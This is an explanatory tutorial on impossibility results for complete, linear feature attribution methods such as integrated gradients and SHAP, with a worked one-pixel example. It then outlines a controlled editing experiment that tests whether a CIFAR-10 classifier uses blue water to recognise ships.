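Attributions can't reliably answer some questions about a network, however carefully someone computes them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a person who sees only the attributions and has to decide which of two ways the class score behaves when one pixel changes by up to *δ*. For example, the score might stay constant or rise.

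The theorem has three main conditions:

- The method is complete, relative to either a single baseline or the average over several.
- The method is linear. If the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then each pixel gets the attribution that its own function would get.
- The class of possible networks is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the image with simple piecewise linear behaviour further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

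The baseline must also lie outside the range of changes being considered, as a black baseline usually does. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

Let the sensitivity be the probability of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and the specificity the probability of accepting the first when that is present, each for the least favourable network. For any rule based on the attributions alone,

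$$\text{specificity}\;\le\;1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so no such rule can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

One pixel is enough to see why. Let its value be 0.8 and the baseline 0. Completeness forces the attribution to equal *f*(0.8) − *f*(0), whatever happens in between:

| Score *f*(*x*) | *f*(0) | *f*(0.8) | Attribution | Slope at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
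| min(1, 2*x*) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.25*x* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| min(3.5*x*, 1.8 − *x*) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first three functions have the same attribution, but near 0.8 one is flat, one rises and one falls. The first and last functions are identical near 0.8 but have different attributions. The argument extends to whole images by linearity, because a network could compute one of these functions from a single pixel and ignore the other pixels.

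The plain gradient is neither complete nor dependent on a baseline, and it gives the correct result in the last column. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always gives the correct answer for sufficiently small changes. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, because the slope may be different a short distance away.

The theorem concerns the worst case among all the networks in the class, and training might rarely produce such a network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks. They varied single features by up to 10% of their range and compared the network's response with the one predicted from the attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images all five methods were comparable to guessing. This is a demanding test because a single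 pixel seldom matters much in a photograph, and maps could still be more informative about whole regions.

Despite the theorem, complete attributions do correctly divide up the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, so they are useful to someone who wants to know that. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation because they are not complete, but this is not a reason to prefer them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit on ranking correlated features by importance. Its examples are decision trees and linear models, but neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated too.

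Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question concretely and then running the network many times on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, one can add and remove a watermark to see whether it changes the prediction. Maps are still useful for deciding which changes to try.

### Does "ship" depend on blue water?

The question of whether a CIFAR-10 network relies on water to recognise ships is too vague to test, because the network might use the blue colour, the texture of the waves or the absence of a road. A testable question is how much the ship score's lead over each other class changes if the water loses its colour but keeps its brightness.

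To find out whether a network relies on water to recognise ships, someone first has to outline the water by hand in, say, 300 of the 1,000 test photographs of ships. A hundred of these can be used to explore the maps and the other 200 for the test, so that the hypothesis isn't tested on the images it came from. If water covers 35% of the pixels but gets 60% of the absolute attribution on average, and a much smaller share in a network with random weights, the hypothesis is worth testing.

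The gradient can also predict the effect of the edit. Let *δ* be the change in each colour value when the water turns grey, and *L* the ship score minus the truck score. For small changes,

$$\Delta L\approx\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

This sum keeps the signs and the three colour channels, which a brightness map discards. It can reveal small effects that add up across the water even if no single pixel in the map is bright.

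Turning the water grey is less likely to disrupt the network than covering it with a black rectangle, because grey water exists in real photographs. A control edit changes colours outside the water by the same total amount, which shows how the network responds to altered colours in general.

```
train 5 networks with different random seeds
for net in networks:
    for x in the 200 test ships reserved for the test:
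        versions = original
                   water turned grey, brightness kept
                   water turned green, brightness kept
                   control: equal colour change outside the water
        for v in versions:
            S = net(v)                       # all ten class scores
            record S[ship] - S[k] for each other class k
            record the predicted class
average the changes for each net, with standard errors
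```

If the changes in lead have a standard deviation of 3, the standard error of their mean over 200 photographs is 3/√200, or about 0.2. Recording the scores for all classes matters because airplanes and birds often appear against blue too. Suppose grey water lowers the lead of "ship" over "truck" from 6.0 to 2.5 and the control edit lowers it only to 5.6, while the lead over "airplane" rises from 3.0 to 3.8 with grey water. This would mean that the network uses blue water to tell ships from trucks but not from airplanes. The green version shows whether the network relies on blue in particular or on any colour. If the control edit had also lowered the lead over "truck" to 2.5, the effect would not be specific to water.

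A lack of change is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues point out that when either of two features is enough, removing one appears to have no effect. The remedy is to edit the hull as well, for example by filling it in with the surrounding colours. Imagine these leads over "truck":

| | Blue water | Grey water |
|---|---|---|
| hull visible | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| hull filled in | 5.5 | −1.0 |

Editing out either feature alone barely changes the prediction, but editing out both reverses it. The network uses both features, and each makes up for the loss of the other.

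The opposite edit is to colour the road blue in photographs of trucks and count how many the network then classifies as ships. This tests whether blue water is enough by itself, and Adebayo and colleagues used the same check to identify their shortcut networks. Pasting in real water from ship photographs adds the texture of the waves. If the network classifies many trucks as ships with the pasted water but not with the blue road, it responds more to waves than to colour.
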